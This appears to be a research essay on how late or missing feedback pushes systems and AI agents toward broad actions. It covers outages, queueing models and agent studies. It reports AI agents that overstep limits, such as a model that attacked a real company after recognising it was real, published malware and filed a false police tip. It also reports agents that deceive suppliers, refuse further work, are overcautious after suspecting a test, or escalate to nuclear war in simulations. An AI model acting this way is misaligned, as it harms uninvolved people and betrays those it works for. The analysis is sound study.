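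A direct test would let people choose between a targeted action and an indiscriminate one. The experimenter would vary the age of the reports while keeping the hazard, the cost of each action and the decision time the same. If people chose the indiscriminate action more often as the reports got older, this would show that delay can make people act less selectively. To find out whether they were overreacting, the experimenter would also have to calculate when the indiscriminate action was the better choice. Participants would need to know whether an earlier action was still taking effect. Otherwise, the experimenter could not distinguish a deliberate choice of the indiscriminate action from repeated orders like those in the beer game.

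## What happens when the fallback is triggered by a timer?

The players in these experiments chose each response as they went along. The designer of a system that acts on a timeout has to choose the action and the waiting time in advance, and so has to guess why an answer might not come.

Some default actions are harmless to others. A spacecraft that switches to a minimal safe mode after a long radio silence affects only its own mission. But a security agent that locks every account when an analyst doesn't reply to its query affects everyone who uses those accounts. The analyst might not have replied because an intruder cut the connection, or because the analyst is busy with 40 other alarms. The agent locks the accounts either way, so the number of lockouts depends on how busy the analysts are as well as on what intruders do.

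### A queue of requests

Suppose a security firm answers such requests for hundreds of companies. Its reviewers clear an average of 10 requests a minute, in order of arrival. If a request gets no answer within one minute, the agent that sent it locks every account at its company.

Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive each minute, μ the average number that the reviewers can clear, and T the timeout. In the long run, the probability that a new request finds n others ahead of it is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ = λ/μ. This probability shrinks by the same factor for every extra request in the queue. As a result, each time the reviewers finish a request, there is the same chance, 1 − ρ, that it is the new one, however long it has already waited. The reviewers finish μ requests a minute, so the new request gets its answer at a constant rate of μ(1 − ρ) = μ − λ per minute. The probability that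 it is still waiting after a time T is therefore

P = e^(−(μ − λ)T).

At 8 requests a minute, the probability of a lockout is e^(−2), or about 14%. At 9.5 a minute, it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A 19% rise in the request rate therefore makes a lockout the usual outcome rather than an exception.

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer | Share that time out | Lockouts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
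| 5 | 12 seconds | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 30 seconds | 14% | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1 minute | 37% | 3.3 |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes | 61% | 5.8 |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes | 90% | 9.0 |

At 9.5 requests a minute, the reviewers are still idle 5% of the time, so a manager who looks only at their workload might think the team is coping. To bring the share of timeouts back to 14%, the firm would have to lengthen the timeout to four minutes, which would also give real intruders four times as long.

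The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that the time needed for each one varies randomly around six seconds, and that the team works on one request at a time. Ten reviewers who each needed a minute per request would also clear 10 requests a minute, but many requests would time out even with no queue. The formula also describes a long-run average, which can take hours to reach at 9.5 requests a minute. At 10 or more, the queue keeps growing until almost every request times out, so there is no such average.

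Another assumption is that reviewers still answer requests that have already timed out. If they skipped those requests, the share of timeouts would be about 5% at 8 requests a minute and 13% at 9.5. Much of the jump from 14% to 61% therefore comes from the time reviewers spend on requests that have already timed out.

### The Waymo stoppage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may still ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait until somebody answers.

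There was no timeout after which a waiting car would drive on. By default, a car stood still from the moment it requested help, and it blocked the road for as long as the response took.

According to the filing, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars stopped abruptly at dark signals and others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing traffic to swerve around them.

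Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the backlog of requests led to delays "in some cases".

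It isn't possible to calculate how many of the 1,593 stops happened because of slow answers. Waymo says the total includes stops due to congestion, other drivers' behaviour and ordinary traffic. Most cars later drove on, which would fit either a late answer or a traffic jam that cleared. The city couldn't check, because Waymo kept the length and location of individual stops confidential.

City records suggest that slow answers were only part of the problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Many of the reports mention traffic lights, but some don't. Almost three hours before the surge in requests, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The outage also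 disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with the remote workers altogether. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some stalled cars also blocked other robotaxis.

Slow answers still best explain the long waits at dark signals after about 5 p.m. Waymo's account of overloaded staff fits the city's difficulty reaching the company by phone. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

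Stopping a single car is a narrow and usually cautious response, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same part of a city can block buses, ambulances and each other. The queue formula assumes independent requests, but here one power cut prompted many cars to ask at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and they worked during smaller outages. It has since changed the system so that cars in a regional power cut no longer need to ask about dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

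### Backup relays and the 2003 blackout

Power companies use timers to keep a response narrow whenever possible. A protective relay monitors a power line and opens a circuit breaker if it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the wire. The primary relay reacts within a fraction of a second and disconnects only the faulty line. If its breaker sticks, backup relays further away must cut off power to the fault instead.

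Backup relays typically wait a second or two to give the primary relay and its breaker time to work. They also disconnect a larger area, because the breakers they control are at the far ends of the neighbouring lines. Suppose five lines meet at a substation and one develops a fault. Normally, the primary relay opens only that line. If the line's breaker at the substation sticks closed, the backup relays must open the other four lines at their far ends, and everyone who depends on the substation loses power.

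The relay's timeout provides useful information, whereas an analyst who hasn't responded may just be busy. If a fault is still there after a second, the primary protection has probably failed, and only a wider disconnection can stop the fault. The method depends on the relay correctly recognising a fault.

Many relays detect faults by dividing a line's voltage by its current. A nearby fault makes the result very low, and a more distant one makes it moderately low. A "zone 3" backup relay also has to detect faults on neighbouring lines, so it reacts to higher values than a primary relay does. A heavy load can produce such values without a fault. For example, if the voltage drops by 10% and the current doubles, the result falls to 45% of normal.

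This happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003. Several lines had already failed, and the remaining ones were carrying the extra power. At 4:05:57 p.m., a zone 3 relay disconnected the heavily loaded line between Sammis and Star. The North American Electric Reliability Council's report on the *August 14, 2003, Blackout* calls this a "seminal event", after which failures began to spread beyond north-eastern Ohio. The joint US-Canadian task force that ran the official inquiry found that the line had no fault and the relay had worked as designed. Waiting a second or two could not have prevented the mistake, because an overload can last many minutes.

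Each disconnected line pushed more power onto others, whose relays then also responded to the overload as if it were a fault. The task force concluded that zone 3 relays and zone 2 relays, which have a shorter reach and delay, had sped up the spread of the blackout across Ohio and Michigan, leaving operators no time to intervene. About 50 million people lost power. US regulators later adopted a *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), which specifies how much load relays must tolerate without tripping.

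The relays misclassified up-to-date measurements, so their part in the blackout is not an example of old information leading to wide actions. The operators at the local power company, FirstEnergy, did have old information. Their alarm software had failed at 2:14 p.m., and they did not realise how many lines they had lost. According to the task force, the operators might have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The late information first led the operators to do too little, and the automatic disconnections that followed were far wider than the cut they had failed to make.

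### When timeouts cause more timeouts

Computer systems can get stuck in a similar loop even if no equipment fails permanently. When a program gets no reply to a request, it commonly resends it. This works well if the first message got lost, but if the server is merely slow, the extra copy adds to its work, which slows its replies further and leads to more copies.

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to cases in which a system stays in a bad state after the original trigger has gone. They regard the loop that sustains the failure, rather than the trigger, as the root cause because, as Brooker (2021) explains, many different triggers can start the same loop.

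*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Rebecca Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no reply within 5 seconds tries again, up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server does not recover during the remaining half hour of the simulation, but it does recover if the limit is 35.

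The reason is that a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the clients wait, so nearly every reply comes too late to be useful, as with the reviewers who answered expired requests. Each request can lead to six attempts, so 5 new requests a second can become as many as 30, enough to keep the queue full. A queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear. The server turns away more requests, but the ones it accepts get a reply in time, so their senders don't try again.

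A surge doesn't have to be very large to cause a lasting overload if the server has little spare capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. Once more than 140 requests are waiting, a new one will take longer than four steps to be answered. If clients repeat each request just once, the load then doubles from 30 to 60 requests per step. In the simulation, the server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests kept growing.

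In this model, the client repeats a request that may have got lost and the server works through its queue, each of which is sensible on its own. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the failure comes from their interaction, and that cutting new requests is often a poor remedy. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt. It can also disappear if the server handles original requests before repeats, which avoids the extra waiting.

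The clients make the same mistake as the beer game players who reordered beer that was already on its way. Each retry concerns only one client and one task, but the response becomes indiscriminate when engineers try to end the failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) examined 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by limiting or dropping requests, which can also affect users unconnected to the original problem. The cases came from a search of hundreds of public incident reports, so they show what can happen in serious outages but not how often timeouts lead to one.

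### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and databases to other companies, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several ways that delay made the outage worse.

The outage began when a program acted on an out-of-date check. Programs at AWS regularly update the list of network addresses through which customers reach a database called DynamoDB. One of them checked that its new list was more recent than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays. By the time it installed its list, another program had installed a newer one. The second program then deleted the older list as part of a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region. The damage was wide, without either program selecting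 a wide action, because both were changing a list that the whole region relied on.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but AWS still couldn't start new rented computers properly. A management system has to keep an up-to-date lease, or temporary registration, for each physical server. Many leases had expired during the database failure, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before it could complete them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m., three hours after they had repaired the original fault, all the leases were back. The sequence closely matches the definition of a metastable failure, with lease attempts in place of client requests.

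The delays also led to an automatic action that was wider than necessary. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among computers, use regular health checks to find and remove faulty machines. That morning, some new computers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the checks even though they were healthy. The load balancers removed them, restored them when they passed the next check, and sometimes removed them again. This extra work slowed the checking system. The late checks then triggered an automatic failover, which takes capacity in a whole group of data centres out of service and relies on the others. Some customers' remaining computers couldn't handle all the traffic, and connections failed.

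This AWS incident is better evidence for the hypothesis than the Waymo stoppage or the 2003 blackout, because late information about individual machines led directly to the removal of many healthy ones. The automatic failover was causing the harm, since the connection errors stopped after engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m. and the healthy machines returned to service. AWS has since planned a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way.

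## Do AI agents act more broadly when feedback is late or missing?

The load balancers at AWS followed rules that engineers had written. An AI agent built on a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has more freedom. It reads a description of the situation, writes its reasoning and then chooses an action, such as a web search, an email or a computer command. If a reply is late, the agent can wait, check again, repeat the action or try a much broader one, and its developers may not know in advance which it will do.

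Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents in games that don't pause, negotiations with deadlines, simulated businesses and simulated nuclear crises. Like most of the experiments on people, most of these tests measure how well the subjects cope with time. Few offer a clear choice between a narrow action and a broad one.

### Where the delay comes from

A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it writes 8,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second before acting, it takes 80 seconds to decide. Most agents receive no new observations until they have acted, so they would act on information at least 80 seconds old.

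The information can also be old before the reasoning starts. Agents get information through tools, such as a search engine or a database, and each result stays in the text the model reads at later steps. Without a timestamp, a stock price from an hour ago looks the same as one from a second ago.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents account for the time that has passed since an earlier tool result. The researchers created conversations in 76 settings, from stock trading to published regulations. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. The researchers varied the time since that result, asked people which option they would prefer, and kept the 3,016 cases in which people had a clear preference.

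An agent's score is the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the agents did about that well without time stamps. Even the best scored below 65% when every message had a time stamp. Some errors came from relying on outdated results, and others from looking up facts that hardly ever change. Adding instructions to the prompt helped most models little, while further training looked more promising.

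An agent that doesn't notice its information is old may sometimes not take a wide action, because it can't work out that a targeted one will probably miss. For example, a security agent may disable an account that the intruder left two hours ago and then stop.

### Keeping track of pending actions

Even an agent that knows its information is old has to remember what it has done since that information was collected. Suppose the security agent's reports are always two steps old, and the latest one places the intruder in account 17. If the agent has already sent a command to disable that account, it should probably wait for the result, but if it has sent nothing, it should act now. The report is the same in both cases, so the agent can't choose well from the report alone.

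The standard theory of step-by-step decisions uses a model called a Markov decision process. In this model, the current state and the next action contain everything that helps to predict what happens next. Delay breaks this assumption, and researchers restore it by adding the pending actions to the state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* defines the augmented state as

x = (s, a₁, …, a_d),

where s is the last state the agent observed, d is the delay in steps, and a₁ to a_d are the actions the agent has chosen since then without seeing their results. The augmented state contains all the information the agent could have at that moment, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again. At each step, the oldest action leaves the list and the newest one joins it.

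This solution quickly becomes unwieldy as the delay grows. With |S| possible states, |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, there are |S||A|^d augmented states, because each of the d pending actions could be any of the |A| actions. Suppose the intruder could be in any of 1,000 accounts, and the agent can disable any one account, lock them all or wait, which makes 1,002 possible actions. There are 1,000 states without a delay, about a million with a delay of one step, about a billion with two steps and about a trillion with three.

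An agent that learns by trial and error can't try a trillion states one by one. It also gets little immediate guidance when actions take effect late, as in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, because the next reward depends on the present state and the oldest pending action, not on what the agent chooses now. Recent work such as *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) still starts from the augmented state.

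The growth of |S||A|^d makes good decisions harder to learn, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to act broadly. |S||A|^d is the number of situations the agent must tell apart, most of which differ only in what the agent has already done. The factory manager in the beer game who ignored all the beer on its way used only s and left out the rest of x. A language model usually has its recent actions in the text it reads, but it can still give them too little weight.

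### Deciding several steps at once

Slow reasoning encourages an agent to choose several actions at a time, which roboticists call an "action chunk". Suppose a robot arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, but its model takes 200 milliseconds to respond. The model must then produce at least four commands at a time, or the arm will run out before the next chunk is ready. The arm carries out the first command in a chunk 200 milliseconds after the observation it is based on, and the fourth 350 milliseconds after. In general, if a step is the time between commands and the model takes d steps to respond, the last command in each chunk is based on an observation at least 2d − 1 steps old.

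A chunk of commands makes an action longer, but not necessarily broader. If someone moves a cup while a robot arm is reaching for it, the arm closes on empty air and nothing else is affected. The action becomes broader only if each command affects something new, as when a security agent runs a script that disables 50 accounts without checking whether disabling the first few was enough.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested language models in three games that continue while the model reasons. The player crosses a busy road in one game, steers a growing snake towards apples in another, and cooks with a partner in the third. The games advance one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, which is to keep moving in the same direction or, in the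 cooking game, to stand still.

Agents that reasoned at length and then carried out a plan of several moves saw their average score fall from 0.92 out of 1 to 0.05 when the researchers cut the time for each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned about its earlier position, and it hit a wall when the agent followed the outdated plan. Agents that had to answer within every step coped with the time pressure, but their score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 in difficult games. The researchers got better results by running two models at once, one that planned and one that read the unfinished plan and acted on the latest observation. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure.

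### Acting too late or acting wrongly

Researchers can also use a game to see whether an agent fails by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a small language model to guide a frog through traffic. The first trained in a game that waited for its answer. The second had to stop reasoning and act before every update. The third trained under gradually increasing time pressure and received new observations while still reasoning.

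The table shows how often each copy failed at a round trip across the road, a task it had not seen in training. The first percentage in each cell is for failures through inaction, such as when a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. The second is for failures through wrong moves.

| Tokens between updates | Trained without time pressure | Forced to act before every update | Trained under increasing time pressure |
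|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51%, 0% | 0%, 3% | 3%, 2% |
| 200 | 92%, 0% | 0%, 72% | 5%, 3% |
| 100 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 73% | 12%, 0% |
| 50 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 76% | 19%, 12% |

The copy that had never trained under time pressure had learned to avoid wrong moves and made none at any speed, but it often failed to move in time. When forced to act, the model made errors instead of doing nothing. In a separate test with the snake game, Schneider and colleagues found that receiving observations during reasoning raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94 when updates came every 200 tokens, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when they came every 50 tokens.

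The frog can only move one square at a time, so these agents had no broad action to choose. In Dumnich and Wolfe's shooting game, a player with old information could use an imprecise gun, but the road and snake games have no equivalent. The results do show that inaction is a common way for slow agents to fail, which a test that counted only overreactions would miss.

### Deadlines without a clock

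In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) ran negotiations in which they could withhold one kind of feedback, the time remaining. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played a manager and a job candidate who had to agree on salary, holidays and other terms within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute.

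When the agents were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When every message also included the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). Offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but agents were much more likely to accept them when they were told the time remaining.

The agents could already reach a deal quickly. Their messages averaged about 90 words, or 36 seconds of speech, so the four-minute limit allowed six messages. When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, the agents reached a deal in 99% of negotiations with a five-message limit and 98% with a six-message limit. Evidently, they could keep track of the number of messages but not the elapsed time. Reminding them of the original time limit did not consistently help, and telling them to estimate the elapsed time themselves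 helped some models and hurt others.

An agent unaware of a deadline has no reason to make a drastic last-minute move. Here, missing feedback led to fewer agreements, with no sign of more extreme offers.

Agents can also lose track of whether an action has worked. In the simulated home of *Words to World* (2026), coding agents often scheduled the right kind of action, such as changing a device's setting, but the device or the room still wasn't in the required state by the deadline. Checking the result earlier might have left time for a correction.

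### The vending machine and the FBI

A late delivery led some early agents to act drastically in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). In this test from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent to fill the machine. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and goods arrive a few days after an order. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

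The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with cash and goods worth $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

Many failures began the same way. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its assistant to fill the machine. The goods were not due until later that day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the email that announces each delivery or by checking the stock again in the afternoon.

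In the shortest Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent instead looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. The $2 daily fee continued because the machine was still running. The agent then wrote to the FBI to report the charges as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money. The supplier had sent the goods, but the agent had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. The agent sent a threatening email every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50. Other models did too little after similar misunderstandings. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half its money left, while OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using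 its tools correctly and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

Closing a whole business over one failed delivery is a broad response, and involving the FBI draws in people who had nothing to do with it. The delivery delay contributed, because the first attempt to fill the machine would have worked if the goods had already arrived. But the assistant correctly reported that there was nothing to put in the machine, so the agent drew the wrong conclusion from current information. This fits the case in which an agent mistakes a lack of feedback for failure, rather than the one in which it knowingly acts broadly because its information is old.

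Full memory doesn't explain the failures by itself. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.17) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. Sonnet kept selling goods for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, giving the agent more memory made its results worse. An agent also rereads its recent messages before it writes the next one, so one alarmed email may make another more likely.

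The experiment can't show how much the delay mattered, because every model faced the same kind of delivery schedule. A version in which goods always arrived before the agent's working day began would help answer this.

### Newer models in a messier business

Andon Labs' newer test, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. According to the research group Epoch AI, it adds delayed and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

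Models have improved greatly since the first test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages over six runs each, as of September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Despite late deliveries, all of these models turned $500 into at least 18 times as much, so a late delivery no longer makes the business fail in a typical run. The models could still improve a lot, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. The scores don't show how broadly the agents reacted to any one delay, and the new test introduced several kinds of problems at once.

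The newer agents also misbehaved in ways that had little to do with delay. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Both benefited, whereas the early agents got nothing from their threats and closures.

Unreliable feedback can also make an agent act too cautiously. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model identified the task as a test, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as possible exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its caution resembles that of a policymaker who takes a smaller action when unsure of its effect, although the model's doubts were about whether the business was real.

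### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a more controlled test of how language models handle deliveries still in transit. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four human players with language models and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Shipments typically took two weeks to arrive.

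The older models made worse versions of the mistakes people made and had about twice the students' costs. Newer models that reason before answering did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs than the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, had 77% lower costs.

The runs behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 games but reached 8,644 in the worst one, even though the game and the customers' orders were the same each time. With Qwen-3 4B, orders varied little between games for the retailer, more for the wholesaler, and most for the distributor and factory. The differences also grew as each game went on. A slightly unusual order changes the stock and pending deliveries, which then affect later orders.

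Long and colleagues tested whether the swings came from random noise in the model's answers. They asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the swings remained. They attribute the problem to systematic errors, including overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer already on its way. Telling the agents what customers were buying that week lowered costs for all four models tested, by 7 to 38%, but information about stock and pending deliveries helped little and often made the swings worse.

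A spending limit worked better for the weaker players. With a fixed budget, an agent could no longer respond to a shortage with an enormous order. Costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which seldom overreacted severely.

These results are good evidence that language models can overreact when feedback is slow. They don't show whether longer delays lead to bigger overreactions, because the repeated games all used the same delays. As with human players, an oversized order is a stronger action rather than a broader one, although the resulting swings affect everyone further up the chain.

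### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

Time pressure had its most dramatic effect in simulated nuclear crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out nuclear war scores 1,000.

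Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve ended at a fixed turn. The table compares the two models with the clearest results. The wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2: wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
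| Claude Sonnet 4: median of the highest level reached | about 850 | about 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, even while losing, but when there was a deadline it often held back until near the end and then escalated sharply. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it chose level 80 on turn 18 and level 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, on turn 19. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and on turn 19 it raised GPT-5.2's attack to all-out war (level 1,000). GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times through such an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, also in a game with a deadline.

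The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a time limit. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline included disputes about alliances and shifts of power, while its games with a deadline included a regime fighting for survival and a country afraid of a nuclear first strike. Those last two situations might provoke escalation even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that the consistency of each model's behaviour points to the deadline. With so few games, a repeat that varied only the deadline would be much more convincing.

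Late feedback did not cause the escalation, even if the deadline did. In both kinds of game, the models received the results of each turn before the next one, so their information was equally recent. The deadline changed the value of waiting, because a leader who is losing on the last turn has no later chance to recover and is certain to be defeated by showing restraint. GPT-5.2 could also track how close the deadline was, because the game counted turns. The GPT-5.1 negotiators likewise handled a limit on messages well, but failed when they had to keep track of seconds.

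The scores also combine several things that have to be separated to answer this question. A strategic threat scores higher than a nuclear campaign, even though the campaign kills people and the threat may not. When GPT-5.2 chose the campaign, it described the strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed area. Its action became far more violent, but its reasoning still showed an attempt to limit the strikes' reach.

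### A missing target and a search of 9,000 others

Outside simulations, evidence comes mainly from incidents that developers have investigated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that began searching very widely after it failed to reach its target. In a security exercise, Anthropic had asked several models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the exercise.

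In one run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's system. It treated the computers it found as part of the exercise. Later it discovered that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

The model couldn't make its targeted action work, so it extended its search to thousands of other computers. The missing target probably triggered the search, but other factors explain its breadth better than missing feedback does. The instructions set no limit on where the model could look, and a faulty set-up gave it access to the whole internet. The model also believed that nobody outside the exercise could be harmed, so it had no reason to consider collateral harm. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models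 off the internet.

Faster feedback about the target would have made little difference, since the model could not reach it. Earlier evidence that the other computers were real might have ended the search sooner, judging by how the model behaved once it had that evidence. Late information may therefore have prolonged this broad search, which began for other reasons.

A second incident started in a similar way but stayed narrow. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked only that company. In all four runs it came to recognise that the systems were real, and it continued anyway. The first incident involved a search of thousands of targets, but the models and exercises differed, so the comparison can't show why the second stayed narrow.

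In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 acted indiscriminately even though it was getting prompt feedback. It published malicious software in a public library, expecting only the fictional company to install it. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model saw that automated scanners were installing it but mistook them for actors in the exercise, much as the Patriot crew misidentified a friendly aircraft.

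Anthropic found these three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs for signs of unintended internet access. The review wasn't designed to measure how agents react to a missing reply. Many other agents may have failed to reach a target and then tried again or given up, so the incidents can't show how often a missing reply leads to a wider search.

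## How could late responses lead to a catastrophe?

People could recover from most of the wide responses described so far. Companies reopen accounts, stalled cars drive on and engineers restore power. A catastrophe would need a much larger hazard, a much more damaging response, or both. Delay could contribute to one through a chain of five steps:

1. People discover a hazard late.
2. By then it has spread.
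3. Narrow responses no longer reach all of it.
4. Only very wide responses remain.
5. Since even these may soon come too late, somebody authorises them in advance, and they begin with little further thought.

The wide response might then do more harm than the hazard, especially after a false alarm. It might also fail, and the hazard would then do the damage. A catastrophe happens this way only if each step leads to the next, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

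### Late discovery and spread

AI developers sometimes discover problems very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case in which one of the company's models broke into real computers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did so in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the relevant ones. It then searched roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

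A hazard that people discover late hasn't necessarily spread. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). There was still only one false tip, and the police could discard it as easily as on the first day.

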